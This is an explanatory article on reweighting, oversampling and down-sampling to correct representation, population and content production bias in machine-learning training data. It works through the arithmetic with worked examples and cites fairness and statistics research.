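# Reweighting and down-sampling to correct representation and population bias in training datasets

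## What do reweighting, oversampling and down-sampling do to a dataset?

Reweighting, oversampling and down-sampling change how much each group of people counts in a machine-learning model's training data. Developers use them when a dataset holds far more material by or about some people than others, and collecting more would take too long or cost too much. All three work only with data the developer already has.

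A training dataset is a collection of examples. For a language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, an example is a piece of text. For a system that reads mammograms, it is an image with a label, the correct answer. A group is a set of examples that share an attribute of their author or subject, such as gender, language or region. A man's biography of a woman falls in a different group depending on whether the developer sorts by the author's gender or the subject's.

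The model is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers, called parameters. The loss is a score for how wrong the model is on one example. A language model, for instance, predicts the next word of a text, and its loss is high when it gave a low probability to the word that follows. Training adjusts the parameters to make the average loss over the dataset as small as possible. Kimura and Hino (2024), in *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning*, write this average as the sum of the losses on all n examples, divided by n. Every example therefore counts equally, so a group counts in proportion to its size.

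### Why a small group has little influence

Take a dataset of 10,000 documents, 9,000 from group A and 1,000 from group B. Let L_A be the model's mean loss on A's documents and L_B its mean loss on B's. The average that training tries to lower is then

0.9 × L_A + 0.1 × L_B.

Suppose a change to the parameters lowers L_A by 0.02 and raises L_B by 0.15. The average loss falls by 0.003, so training tends to make the change, even though L_B rises by more than seven times as much as L_A falls. If A and B had equal shares, the same change would raise the average by 0.065, and training would tend to avoid it.

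Conflicts of this kind arise in practice, although a model with enough capacity may serve both groups well, in which case their shares of the data matter less. In *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018) use the term "representation disparity" for a low average loss that hides a high loss on a small group, as when speech recognisers work well overall but badly for people with minority accents. They also show that the gap can grow when people who get poor service stop using the product, because the next round of training data then contains even fewer of them. In one of their simulations, two groups start with equal numbers and similar accuracy, but random fluctuations alone create an imbalance, and after 500 rounds of retraining hardly any examples from one group are left.

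A small group also provides less information about its members. Shahbazi, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Bias in Data*, imagine a medical dataset of adults aged 18 to 60 in which pregnant people make up 5%. Even if the sample matches the population, the model has few pregnant patients to learn from and is likely to be less reliable for them. Reweighting, oversampling and down-sampling can restore a small group's influence on the average, but this lack of information is a separate problem.

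### One dataset, three corrections

Suppose the developer of the 10,000-document dataset wants the model to learn from an equal mix of A and B. This intended mix is the target distribution. (Equal shares are a choice; a developer might prefer the groups' shares of some real population.)

Oversampling means drawing examples of the scarce group more often, so some of them repeat. Here the developer draws each B document nine times and each A document once, which makes 18,000 draws, half from each group. Software often makes the draws at random, so one B document may come up six times and another twelve.

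Down-sampling keeps only a random subset of the larger group. The developer keeps 1,000 of A's documents and discards the other 8,000, which leaves a dataset of 2,000. Many papers call this subsampling or undersampling.

Reweighting keeps one copy of every document and multiplies its loss by a weight. The weight is the group's wanted share divided by its actual share, which is 0.5/0.9, or 0.556, for an A document and 0.5/0.1, or 5, for a B document. *Why resampling outperforms reweighting for correcting sampling bias with stochastic gradients* (An, Ying and Zhu, 2020) uses the same rule. The 9,000 A documents then have a total weight of 5,000, as do the 1,000 B documents.

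| | No correction | Oversampling | Down-sampling | Reweighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draws in one pass through the data | 10,000 | 18,000 | 2,000 | 10,000 |
| Different A documents | 9,000 | 9,000 | 1,000 | 9,000 |
| Different B documents | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Appearances of each B document | 1 | 9 | 1 | 1 |
| Weight of an A / a B document | 1 / 1 | 1 / 1 | 1 / 1 | 0.556 / 5 |
| B's share in the average loss | 10% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

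All three methods give the same expected loss, which is the loss that a dataset with the target mix would have given. With oversampling, the average loss is (9,000 × L_A + 9,000 × L_B) / 18,000, and with reweighting it is (5,000 × L_A + 5,000 × L_B) / 10,000. Both equal 0.5 × L_A + 0.5 × L_B. With down-sampling, the average loss depends a little on which A documents are kept, but its mean over all possible random selections is the same.

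Oversampling repeats B's documents, so the model may start to memorise their wording instead of learning what they have in common. It also makes each pass through the data 1.8 times as long. Down-sampling makes each pass one-fifth as long but discards 80% of the dataset, all of it from A. With 1,000 A documents instead of 9,000, the typical sampling error in an estimate of L_A is three times as large.

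Reweighting keeps every example and repeats none, but it makes training noisier. Developers usually train models with stochastic gradient descent, which computes the loss on a small batch of examples and adjusts the parameters a little after each batch. If each batch holds ten documents from the original 9-to-1 mix, about a third of the batches contain no B documents. When a B document does appear, its loss counts five times, so B affects the parameters through occasional large updates. With oversampling, a batch of ten contains five B documents on average, and only about one batch in a thousand has none.

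An and colleagues give a formula for the difference. If each document alone produced an adjustment with a squared size of 1, the average squared size in the 9,000/1,000 example would be 1 after oversampling or down-sampling and 2.78 with weights. Li, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Upsample or Upweight?*, measured the effect in a translation model trained on 56 million English–Czech sentence pairs and only 600,000 English–Romanian ones. The variance in the size of the adjustments from batch to batch was 2.25 with weights and 0.62 with oversampling. The oversampled model also learned faster, though both models reached the same loss with enough training. The matching loss is consistent with the paper's proof that doubling an example's loss has the same effect as adding a second copy of the example when every adjustment uses the whole dataset.

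So equal expected losses do not guarantee equal models, and the difference can go beyond speed. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026), a paper on a software library for making models more robust, reports in its review of earlier work that down-sampling can achieve low error on a minority group in very large networks where reweighting fails.

### What no correction can add

The table's row for B shows 1,000 in every column. If three of B's documents deal with tenancy law, oversampling means the model trains on 27 copies of them in total, but it adds no fourth point of view. Reweighting has the same limit, and it also magnifies any oddities in B's few documents, since an error in one of them now counts five times.

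*Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining* (Chen, Miao and colleagues, 2026) describes a training mix as a sum in which each source's distribution of texts is multiplied by that source's share. For two groups, A and B, this is k_A × P_A + k_B × P_B. The developer chooses the shares k_A and k_B, but the distributions P_A and P_B, meaning what the texts of each group are like, stay as the collection process left them. If most of B's documents come from one city's newspapers and the developer raises B's share from a tenth of the dataset to half, B's texts will still have the same slant towards that city.

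Pollsters also use the term oversampling, but they mean interviewing more people from a small group, which adds information, whereas oversampling an existing dataset only gives the group more influence. Pew Research Center's *Oversampling is used to study small groups, not bias poll results* describes a March survey with 291 Hispanic respondents out of 2,254. To study Hispanic opinion more closely, Pew interviewed 543 Hispanic people out of 2,245 respondents in June, which made the estimates for Hispanic Americans more precise. Pew then weighted the group down from 24% of the sample to about its true share of the population, so that the extra interviews didn't distort the national figures.

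Some methods try to get around the limit by creating artificial examples. In *SMOTE*, Chawla, Bowyer and colleagues (2002) noted that copying rare examples led a decision tree, a model made of successive yes-or-no tests, to draw ever tighter boundaries around those few cases. They instead created each new example at a random point between a rare example and one of its nearest rare neighbours, which loosens the boundaries. Because the new points are not real observations, the method has to assume that whatever lies between two members of the rare class also belongs to it.

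### Where the methods come from and where developers use them

Survey statisticians have long weighted respondents by the inverse of their chance of selection, as in the estimator that Daniel Horvitz and Donovan Thompson published in 1952. *Learning from Survey Training Samples* (Clémençon, Bertail and Papa, 2016) applied such weights to model training. Oversampling and down-sampling became common in machine learning through work in the 1990s on imbalanced classes, where the rare class was an outcome, such as fraud or a tumour, rather than a group of people.

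In an early case that Chawla and colleagues recount, Solberg and Solberg (1996) combined oversampling and down-sampling to detect oil slicks in radar images. They had 42 slicks and 2,471 look-alikes, and drew 100 examples from each class by repeating slicks and discarding look-alikes. The decision tree they trained misclassified 14% of the slicks and 4% of the look-alikes. Without such a correction, overall accuracy can be a very poor guide to how well a model finds the rare class. In *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic*, Intharah, Makjaroen and colleagues (2026) recall a mammography dataset on which a decision tree was about 97% accurate, while always predicting the majority class was 97.68% accurate but never found the rare class.

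The oil-slick model is a classifier, which assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes, while a generative model produces new text or images. Data for a classifier usually comes with a label for each example, so the developer can balance the labels, the groups, or combinations of the two. Most text for a generative model has no separate label, so the developer instead adjusts the shares of groups, languages or sources.

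Papers use these terms differently. *Reweighting is not Harmless* (Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues, 2026) defines reweighting as giving data points different weights during training, but the method it tests, which is common in fairness research, sets each weight by group and label together. *Textual Data Bias Detection and Mitigation* (Görge, Gannamaneni and colleagues, 2025) uses "data reweighting" as the general name for oversampling text by or about a scarce group and down-sampling text from plentiful ones. Readers comparing results across papers need to check which operation each paper performed.

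The stage of training at which the correction is made also matters. In pre-training, the first and by far the longest stage, a model learns general patterns from an enormous body of data. Fine-tuning then trains it further on a smaller dataset to adapt it to a task or a style of behaviour. The *AMALIA Technical Report* (2026) describes both stages for a European Portuguese language model. The developers took an existing multilingual model, reworked the last phase of its pre-training to include 5.8 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) from the web archive Arquivo.pt, and then fine-tuned the result to follow instructions and hold conversations.

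In pre-training, developers usually change how often they draw from each source. Chen and colleagues describe oversampling scarce sources and down-sampling very large ones as common practice when the aim is balance. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (Droste, Fitzek and colleagues, 2026) documents one such case in detail. The developers trained their model on about 27 trillion tokens and deliberately raised the share of German, which made up 15.3% of the pool for the later, high-quality phase of pre-training. For each source, the paper lists the number of tokens, the number of repetitions, and the product of the two, which is the effective number of tokens. A source that they considered and left out appears with zero repetitions. The calculation is the same as for the nine draws of each B document.

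When a correction is applied during fine-tuning, the model has already learned from the uncorrected data. According to Görge and colleagues, most recent studies of balanced text fine-tune an existing model on the corrected data instead of training a new one from scratch. A weak result in such a study may mean that the correction has little effect, or that it came too late to undo what the model learned in pre-training.

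## How do representation bias, population bias and content production bias differ?

The equal mix of A and B in the 10,000-document example was only one possible target. To choose a target, the developer has to say what is wrong with the current mix, and researchers have three terms for that. Representation bias means that some groups appear in the data much more or less than others. Population bias means that the mix of people in the data differs from the mix in a population the data should represent. Content production bias means that groups differ in the language, topics and form of what they write.

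The terms overlap, partly because nobody designed them as a set. Mehrabi, Morstatter and colleagues (2019), in *A Survey on Bias and Fairness in Machine Learning*, took "representation bias" from *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning* (Suresh and Guttag, 2019). They took the other two from *Social Data* (Olteanu, Castillo and colleagues, 2019), a review of research that uses social media posts and similar data. In December 2025, Görge and colleagues defined all three somewhat differently in a table of sixteen kinds of bias in text data.

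### What each definition compares

Olteanu and colleagues define population bias as a systematic difference in "demographics or other user characteristics" between the people in a dataset and a target population, such as between adults on Twitter who say they live in the UK and all adults who live there. A dataset has population bias only relative to some target, so the same posts can represent Twitter's users well but the country poorly. Mehrabi and colleagues keep this meaning. Görge and colleagues shorten it to a data distribution that "does not match the target population", which compares the population with the data itself, such as posts or words, rather than the people who produced it. The two definitions give different results when some people write more than others.

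Definitions of representation bias differ more. Suresh and Guttag define it as under-representing part of the population the model will serve, so that the model works badly for that part. This can happen even with a perfect random sample, as with the pregnant patients in the earlier medical example. Mehrabi and colleagues describe it as bias from "the way we define and sample from a population", and by that definition a perfect sample would seem to be unbiased. In Görge and colleagues' table, representation bias means that social groups "are not equally represented in the data". Olteanu and colleagues have no separate term for it.

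Consider a population that is 95% A and 5% B, and two datasets drawn from it.

| | Random sample (95% A, 5% B) | Equal sample (50% A, 50% B) |
|---|---|---|
| Population bias, as Olteanu and colleagues define it | No | Yes |
| Representation bias, as Görge and colleagues define it | Yes | No |
| Representation bias, as Suresh and Guttag define it | Yes, if B has too few examples for the model to work well | No, if both groups have enough examples |

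An unequal share of the data doesn't always do harm. It matters most where the model can't fill the gap from neighbouring examples. Shahbazi and colleagues describe an experiment in which a classifier learns whether a point lies inside or outside the outline of a cat. When the experimenters removed the training points around one ear, the models missed 54% of the points inside the cat in that area, against less than 5% overall. When they removed a patch away from the outline, performance there differed from the overall figure by only about 4%.

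All three biases can occur together. ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million labelled photographs widely used to train image classifiers, took about 45% of its images from the United States, 1% from China and 2.1% from India, according to Suresh and Guttag. These shares are unequal and far from the shares of the world's population, more than a third of which lives in China and India. A classifier trained on ImageNet did worse on photographs of bridegrooms from India and Pakistan than on those from North America and Western Europe. The low shares probably mattered here because wedding clothes, and therefore the content of the photographs, differ between countries.

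### Equal shares or the shares of a population?

Most of the disagreement is about what "representative" means. *Data Representativity for Machine Learning and AI Systems* (Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard, 2022) separates two of its meanings. A representative sample can be a miniature, in which each group has the same share as in the population, or a sample with good coverage, which includes the population's full variety but not necessarily in the same proportions. Of 108 papers that presented new datasets in one track of the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in 2021, 61.1% used the coverage meaning and 13.9% the miniature meaning, with some using both. At ICCV, a computer-vision conference, the figures for 32 papers were 84.4% and 31.3%. "Representative" in these papers therefore often doesn't mean that the dataset has the same proportions as the population.

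Coverage does not require equal shares. Shahbazi and colleagues compare two ways to measure whether a dataset represents its groups adequately. One sets a minimum ratio between group sizes. With a ratio of 0.8, a dataset of 1,000 men and women needs at least 445 people of the less common gender. The other sets a minimum number of examples per group, whatever the size of the rest, and the paper mentions a rule of thumb of about 30. It also cites US census figures of about 75% White and 7% Asian. A random sample of 1,000 Americans would then contain about 750 White and 70 Asian people, which passes the test of 30 examples but falls far short of a ratio of 0.8. When the population itself is unequal, no dataset can both mirror it and have nearly equal groups. A large enough dataset can, however, mirror the population and still contain a useful number of examples from each group. (Thirty examples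 may be enough to estimate an average, but a language model would need far more text than that.)

The right target depends on the use. A model that estimates what share of the public supports a policy needs data that matches population shares. A speech recogniser that should work equally well for everyone may need more data from small groups than their share of the population. Sometimes matching the population is undesirable. Suresh and Guttag give the example of an image search for "CEO" in 2018, when women headed 5% of Fortune 500 companies. Results that were 5% women would have had no population bias relative to those companies, but Google changed its results to show more women.

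The two targets can be far apart for religion. Görge and colleagues counted words such as "bishop", "rabbi" and "Sunni" in a dataset of 50 million tokens from news, other web pages and English Wikipedia. The last two columns below are calculated from their counts. The weights would give each religion a fifth of the mentions.

| Religion | Mentions | Share of mentions | Weight for equal shares |
|---|---|---|---|
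| Christianity | 16,725 | 60.9% | 0.33 |
| Islam | 5,416 | 19.7% | 1.01 |
| Judaism | 4,227 | 15.4% | 1.30 |
| Hinduism | 724 | 2.6% | 7.59 |
| Buddhism | 377 | 1.4% | 14.57 |

The paper measures representation bias by adding up the absolute differences between each religion's share of mentions and 20%, then halving the sum. The result is 0.41, which means that 41% of the mentions would have to move to another religion to make the shares equal. With five religions, the score can range from 0 to 0.8, which it would reach if every mention concerned a single religion.

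Equal shares would raise Judaism from 15.4% of the mentions to 20%. Matching the world population would instead cut it to well under 1%, the share of people who are Jewish. A dataset with five equal shares has no representation bias as Görge and colleagues define it, but it has a large population bias relative to the world. They acknowledge that some uses may require population proportions, and note that their score can measure population bias if the expected population shares replace the equal ones.

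The choice of groups also matters. Pew Research Center's *How the Global Religious Landscape Changed From 2010 to 2020* (2025) uses seven categories: the same five religions, people with no religion, and other religions such as Sikhism and Daoism. A dataset could score a perfect 0 on the five-religion measure without containing any texts about Sikhs or people with no religion.

### Text by a group and text about it

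The word counts in the table show which religions people write about, but not who wrote the texts. Population bias, as Olteanu and colleagues define it, concerns the users, who are usually the authors.

Correcting the mix of subjects in a dataset can leave the mix of authors unchanged. In figures from 2018, women made up about 11% of the Wikipedia editors who stated their gender. If a developer oversampled Wikipedia's biographies of women until there were as many as of men, men might still have written most of the text, and the model would then learn about women largely from men's point of view. Oversampling text by women would change whose writing the model learns from, but would not ensure that more of it was about women.

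Population shares are also easier to justify as targets for authors than for subjects. If 40% of a country's people belong to a group, it makes sense to ask whether they write 40% of the text meant to reflect the country's opinions. It is less clear that 40% of the text should be about them, since how often people write about a group also depends on history, news and the purpose of the text. For instance, there is no obvious reason for an encyclopedia's coverage of religion to be proportional to the number of believers.

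### A platform where one group posts more

Suppose 60% of a country's people belong to group A and 40% to group B. On a social media platform, 80% of the users are A and 20% are B. Each A user writes three posts and each B user writes one. For every 100 users, A users write 240 posts and B users write 20, so 92.3% of the posts come from A and 7.7% from B.

B's share first fell from 40% to 20% because B members are less likely to use the platform, which is population bias in Olteanu and colleagues' sense. It then fell to 7.7% because the B members who do use the platform post less. This second drop belongs to the review's wider category of behavioural bias, which includes differences in how much people post. Despite its name, content production bias does not cover it, since the term refers only to differences in the content itself.

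Applied to these shares of the posts, the rule from the 10,000-document example gives the weights for three targets.

| Target | Share of A / B | Weight of an A / a B post | One B post counts as much as |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 92.3% / 7.7% | 1 / 1 | 1 A post |
| Equal influence per user | 80% / 20% | 0.867 / 2.6 | 3 A posts |
| Population shares | 60% / 40% | 0.65 / 5.2 | 8 A posts |
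| Equal groups | 50% / 50% | 0.542 / 6.5 | 12 A posts |

The last column separates the causes. A factor of 3 corrects for A users posting three times as often, and a factor of 2.67 corrects for the difference in who uses the platform. Multiplied together, they give 8. Going from 8 to 12 takes another factor of 1.5, which doesn't correct a distortion, because A really is 1.5 times as large as B in the country. A developer who applies it has decided that the groups should count equally despite their different sizes.

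For some purposes, none of these weights is right. If the developer is building a spam filter for this platform, the uncorrected data already matches the 92.3% and 7.7% mix of posts the filter will receive, so there is no population bias to correct. The developer might still give B's posts more weight to reduce errors on them.

### How unequal posting is in practice

The example assumes that all A users post equally often, but posts on real platforms are spread far less evenly. In a 2009 dataset of almost 40,000 active Facebook users, 7% wrote half the posts. In 2011, 2% of 12 million active Twitter users wrote half the posts. In 2013, 4% of Amazon reviewers wrote half the reviews, or 2.5% when counting only reviews that other people had found helpful. About 2,000 people, or 0.04% of registered editors, wrote the first versions of half the articles in English Wikipedia. These figures are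 old, so the percentages may no longer hold. They also leave out people who read without posting.

Such figures alone do not show that one group is over-represented, because the heavy posters might come from all groups in proportion. But they do show a weakness of group weights. If six of the 80 A users (7.5%) write half of A's 240 posts, and population weights give A's posts 60% of the total influence, these six people have 30%. The 20 B users together have 40%. The groups' shares match the country's, but half of A's share comes from six people.

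A developer who knows which posts come from the same account can deal with this by dividing each post's weight by the number of posts its author wrote. Each user then has the same total influence, and the developer can adjust the groups' shares afterwards. However, a careless post by someone who has written nothing else will count as much as everything a frequent poster has written. The method also cannot give any influence to people who never post.

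### What weighting leaves unchanged

Oversampling and down-sampling can reduce some content production bias, but not all of it, although Görge and colleagues list it with the other two biases among the imbalances these methods can reduce. If the dataset contains mostly group A's way of writing because A wrote most of the posts, giving group B's posts more weight will bring in more of B's way of writing. But if the B members who post differ from B members in general, giving their posts more weight won't make them representative of the group.

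Suppose one of the 20 B posts is about farming, but a quarter of B's posts would be about farming if every B member in the country wrote one. Without a correction, the farming post makes up 0.4% of the dataset. The population weight of 5.2 raises its share of the total influence to 2%. If B's posts had reflected the whole group, posts about farming by B members would have had 10%, a quarter of B's 40%. The population weight gives B the right total influence, but it reproduces B's interests only if the members who post resemble those who don't.

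The same applies to style. People write differently to friends, employers and strangers, so even if every member of B used a platform, it would show only some of the ways they write. Olteanu and colleagues similarly observe that two datasets can differ systematically in content even if the same people wrote both. They contrast what users expect of each other on a job-search site with what they expect in an anonymous discussion. If B users post in the formal style people use in official or professional settings, reweighting their posts will not teach a model how they talk at home.

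Researchers have measured many differences of this kind. Studies reviewed by Olteanu and colleagues found that African Americans were more likely to use the hashtag #BlackLivesMatter, and that political tweets during the 2012 US election came disproportionately from users in Washington, DC. German Twitter users tended to use more hashtags, while Korean users replied to each other more often. In 2018 figures for Wikipedia, women made up just under 12% of biography editors but 4% of editors of geography articles. Giving more weight to text by women would therefore probably also shift the dataset's subject matter from geography towards biography, which the developer may not have intended.

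Some distortions affect what people post about their own lives. Olteanu and colleagues cite research in which about 75% of check-ins on Foursquare, a location-sharing app, did not match where users really went, partly because of the app's game-like competition. Other studies found that people post more about extreme or positive experiences than about common or negative ones. Weights based on gender, region or language can't correct for this if every group does it, because common experiences are then underrepresented in every group's posts.

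If content differs because B members really do use other words or care about other subjects, a language model should learn that difference from B's posts. But the posts alone don't show how B members write or think in general. For that, a developer also needs text from B members who don't use the platform and text that B users wrote elsewhere.

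## How are the weights and sampling rates calculated?

So far, each weight has been a group's wanted share divided by its actual share, such as 0.5/0.1 = 5 for a B document in the 10,000-document dataset. That is one case of a general rule. An example's weight is its probability under the target distribution divided by its probability in the data:

w(x) = q(x) / p(x),

where x is an example, q(x) is its probability under the target distribution and p(x) is its probability in the data. Statisticians call this fraction a density ratio, and they call training with such weights importance weighting. A text that is three times as common in the target as in the data gets a weight of 3, and one that is half as common gets 0.5.

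### Why the rule works, and where it fails

Without weights, the average loss is the sum of p(x) × loss(x) over all possible examples. Multiplying each loss by its weight gives

Σ p(x) × [q(x) / p(x)] × loss(x) = Σ q(x) × loss(x).

The p(x) cancels, which leaves the average loss on the target. *Double Debiased Covariate Shift Adaptation Robust to Density-Ratio Estimation* (2023) attributes this result to Shimodaira (2000). In a finite dataset the weighted average will still be somewhat off by chance, but it is unbiased, so it is not systematically too high or too low.

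The cancellation works only if p(x) is above zero wherever q(x) is. *Stratified Learning* (2021) states this as the condition that the data must cover everything that can occur in the target. Suppose the target is 45% A, 45% B and 10% a third group, C, but the dataset has no documents from C. Weights of 0.5 for A and 4.5 for B produce 0.45 × L_A + 0.45 × L_B, and the term 0.1 × L_C is missing. No weight can supply it, because there are no documents from C to apply a weight to. The gap is easy to overlook, since the weighted dataset looks like a 50/50 mix of A and B.

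The developer rarely needs the probability of a particular document, which nobody knows. If the data and the target differ only in their group shares, everything else in the ratio cancels and the weight is the ratio of those shares. If they differ only in their label shares, the weight depends only on the label. *Learning under Target Shift* (2026) extends this case to continuous labels, where the developer can't get the ratio by counting and has to estimate it, which adds another source of error.

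The same weights determine the sampling rates. For oversampling, the developer divides each weight by the smallest one to get the number of times to draw each example. For down-sampling, the developer divides each weight by the largest one to get the probability of keeping an example. If three groups have weights of 0.5, 1 and 4, oversampling draws their examples once, twice and eight times, while down-sampling keeps 12.5%, 25% and 100% of them.

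### Balancing groups and labels together

Groups of the same size can still have very different rates of positive labels. *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination* (Kamiran and Calders, 2011) gives the example of five women and five men who applied for jobs. Employers accepted two of the women and four of the men. Weights based on group size would all be 1, so a classifier trained on these decisions could still learn to prefer men.

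Kamiran and Calders therefore use a target in which group and label are statistically independent, while each group and each label keeps its overall share. Independence means that the probability of a combination is the product of the two separate probabilities. Dividing this product by the combination's actual probability gives the weight:

w = P(group) × P(label) / P(group, label).

Women are 50% of the applicants and 60% of all applicants were accepted, so accepted women should make up 0.5 × 0.6 = 30% of the data. They make up only 20%, so their weight is 0.3/0.2 = 1.5. The table shows the number of people in each combination multiplied by their weight.

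| | Accepted | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 2 × 1.5 = 3 | 3 × 0.67 = 2 |
| Men | 4 × 0.75 = 3 | 1 × 2 = 2 |

After weighting, both groups have an acceptance rate of 60%. Balancing the labels alone, so that acceptances and rejections each carry half the total weight, would have widened the gap from 40 percentage points to 42.

*Evolved Sample Weights for Bias Mitigation* (Saini, Hernandez and colleagues, 2025) provides a second example, with groups of different sizes. It applies the formula to ten firefighters who took a promotion exam. Five of the seven white candidates and one of the three Hispanic candidates were promoted. The table adds the weights for other targets, scaled so that they average 1. W and H stand for white and Hispanic, + for promoted and − for not promoted.

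| Target | Weights of W+ / W− / H+ / H− | Hispanic share of influence | Promotion rate, W / H |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 1 / 1 / 1 / 1 | 30% | 71% / 33% |
| Equal groups | 0.71 / 0.71 / 1.67 / 1.67 | 50% | 71% / 33% |
| Equal labels | 0.83 / 1.25 / 0.83 / 1.25 | 33% | 63% / 25% |
| Kamiran and Calders | 0.84 / 1.4 / 1.8 / 0.6 | 30% | 60% / 60% |
| Equal labels within each group | 0.7 / 1.75 / 1.5 / 0.75 | 30% | 50% / 50% |
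| Four equal combinations | 0.5 / 1.25 / 2.5 / 1.25 | 50% | 50% / 50% |

Group weights correct the Hispanic candidates' small share but leave the gap in promotion rates unchanged. The Kamiran and Calders weights remove that gap but leave the share unchanged, so they don't correct representation bias. *FairBalance* (2021) proposes the weights in the last two rows. Only those in the final row equalize the total weight of both the groups and the labels, and they give a quarter of all the weight to the one Hispanic candidate who was promoted.

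Removing the gap from the data doesn't always remove it from the model. Kamiran and Calders tested their methods on census records of 48,842 people, in which the share with an income above $50,000 was 19.45 percentage points higher among men than among women. A decision tree trained on the uncorrected records had a gap of 16.48 points in its predictions, and deleting the sex column left the gap at 16.65. The best resampling method, which duplicates and removes borderline cases first, reduced it to 3.32 points, while accuracy fell from 86.05% to 84.3%. Plain weights gave a worse trade-off between the gap and accuracy. Equal rates can also be the wrong aim, since Ionescu and colleagues found that these weights can make a model miss more cases in a group whose true rate is higher.

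### What unequal weights cost

A weighted average is usually less precise than a plain average of the same number of examples, because it depends heavily on the few with large weights. The effective sample size measures the loss. It is the number of equally weighted examples that would give an estimate as precise as the weighted data gives:

effective sample size = (sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights).

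The derivation of the formula assumes that every loss has the same variance, v, whatever its weight. The weighted average then has a variance of v × (sum of squared weights) / (sum of weights)², while a plain average of m examples has a variance of v/m. Setting the two equal and solving for m gives the formula. CRAN's *Design Effects and Effective Sample Size* describes an equivalent version that survey statisticians use, which Leslie Kish published in 1965. It divides the number of respondents by 1 plus the squared coefficient of variation of the weights (their standard deviation divided by their mean).

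In the 10,000-document dataset, the weights add up to 9,000 × 0.556 + 1,000 × 5 = 10,000. Their squares add up to 9,000 × 0.309 + 1,000 × 25, or about 27,800. The effective sample size is 10,000² / 27,800, or 3,600, so the typical error is 1.67 times what 10,000 documents from an equal mix would give. Oversampling makes 18,000 draws but has the same effective size, because repeated documents add no information. Down-sampling leaves 2,000 documents with equal weights, so its effective size is 2,000.

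Nearly all the imprecision comes from B, which has half the influence but only 1,000 documents. Adding 1,000 A documents would raise the effective size only from 3,600 to 3,636, while adding 1,000 B documents would raise it to 6,545. No number of extra A documents could raise it above 4,000. If B had only 100 of the 10,000 documents, each B document would need a weight of 50, and the effective size would be 396.

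These figures are approximations because the formula depends only on the weights, not on the losses. *A design effect measure for calibration weighting in single-stage samples* warns that Kish's measure can misstate how much the weights reduce precision when they are related to the quantity being measured. Suppose that A and B have the same mean loss, but the standard deviation of B's losses is three times that of A's. The true effective size is then about 2,200. If the standard deviation of A's losses is instead three times that of B's, the true effective size is 10,000, and the weights do not reduce precision at all.

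### Clipping large weights

*Effects of sampling skewness of the importance-weighted risk estimator on model selection* (2018) describes a common pattern in which most weights are small and a few are very large. Developers can limit the influence of the large weights by clipping, which replaces every weight above a cap with the cap itself. This makes the estimate more precise but changes what it estimates.

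Clipping B's weight to 2 in the 10,000-document dataset doubles the effective size from 3,600 to about 7,200, but reduces B's share of the total weight from 50% to 29%. If the mean loss is 2 on A and 3 on B, the average for the intended mix is 2.5, while the expected clipped average is 2.29. Collecting more data in the same proportions would not correct this error of 0.21. If individual losses have a standard deviation of 1, the typical random error without clipping is 0.017, so clipping makes the estimate much worse.

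Clipping makes more sense when very few examples carry the large weights and the groups have similar mean losses. Suppose that B has only ten of the 10,000 documents and its mean loss differs from A's by just 0.2. Each B document then has a weight of 500, and the estimate's typical random error is 0.16. Capping the weights at 50 reduces the random error to 0.03 and introduces a bias of 0.08, so the estimate improves overall. But the developer can't reliably check the bias, because ten documents are too few to estimate B's true mean well.

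Saini and colleagues limited the weights to between 0 and 2 and searched for them with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines and alters the best candidates found so far. On eleven datasets, these weights often gave better trade-offs between fairness and accuracy than the Kamiran and Calders formula. The advantage was most consistent when the fairness goal was equal rates of favourable predictions. The search requires training a model for every candidate set of weights, whereas the formula requires only counts.

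### Which mix gives the smallest error?

All these calculations take the target mix as given. A developer can choose population shares (survey statisticians call weighting to known shares post-stratification), equal shares, or the mix that minimises the model's average error across the population. *Representation Matters* (Rolf, Worledge and colleagues, 2021) shows that this last mix often contains more of a small group than its population share, even though a group that makes up 10% of the population has only 10% of the weight in that average.

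They model the error on a group, g, as the sum of three terms:

error on g ≈ a / n_g^p + b / n^q + c.

n_g is the number of training examples from the group, and n is the total number from all groups. The first term is the error that only the group's own examples can reduce, and the second is the error that examples from any group can reduce. The constant c is the error that remains however much data the developer collects. The exponents p and q determine how quickly the first two errors shrink as data is added, and a, b and c can differ between groups.

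If n is fixed, only the first term depends on the mix. The average error is lowest when each group's share of the data is proportional to (its population share × a)^(1/(p+1)). For example, if the population is 90% group A and 10% group B, p = 1, and a is the same for both groups, the exponent is 1/2. The square roots of 0.9 and 0.1 are 0.949 and 0.316, so group B should have 0.316/1.265, or 25%, of the training data. The table shows the first term of the error for 10,000 examples and a = 100.

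| B's share of the data | Error on A | Error on B | Average error in the population |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (population share) | 1.1% | 10% | 2.0% |
| 25% (lowest average) | 1.3% | 4% | 1.6% |
| 50% (equal shares) | 2% | 2% | 2.0% |

The reason is diminishing returns. Going from 1,000 to 2,500 B examples lowers the error on B by 6 percentage points, while losing 1,500 of 9,000 A examples raises the error on A by only 0.2 points. Equal shares overcorrect for this purpose, although they give the lowest error on B.

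The best share for B changes with p and a. With p = 0.5, it is 19%. With p = 1 but B easier to learn, so that its a is a ninth of A's, it falls back to 10%. Rolf and colleagues prove that when a is the same for all groups, any group whose share of the population is average or smaller should make up at least that share of the data. Their formula has the same form as temperature sampling, which developers of multilingual models use to give small languages more weight.

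In the model, n_g is the number of distinct examples from a group, so drawing the same B document nine times does not raise it. The result applies when a developer has a fixed budget, such as for labelling or computing, and can choose which examples to spend it on. That situation is closer to a pollster's oversampling than to repeating documents. The result gives no reason to discard A documents without replacing them, because in this model a smaller total never reduces any group's error.

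### How well the model holds up

Rolf and colleagues tested these ideas on five datasets: photographs of animals and vehicles, images of skin lesions, book reviews, records of online students, and census data. They kept the size of each training set fixed and varied one group's share from 0 to 100%. The average error changed little over a wide middle range but rose sharply at some extremes, such as when animals made up less than 10% of the photographs or people aged 55 and over made up less than 20% of the skin images. Errors on individual groups varied much more. A developer can therefore often improve results for one group while barely raising the average error.

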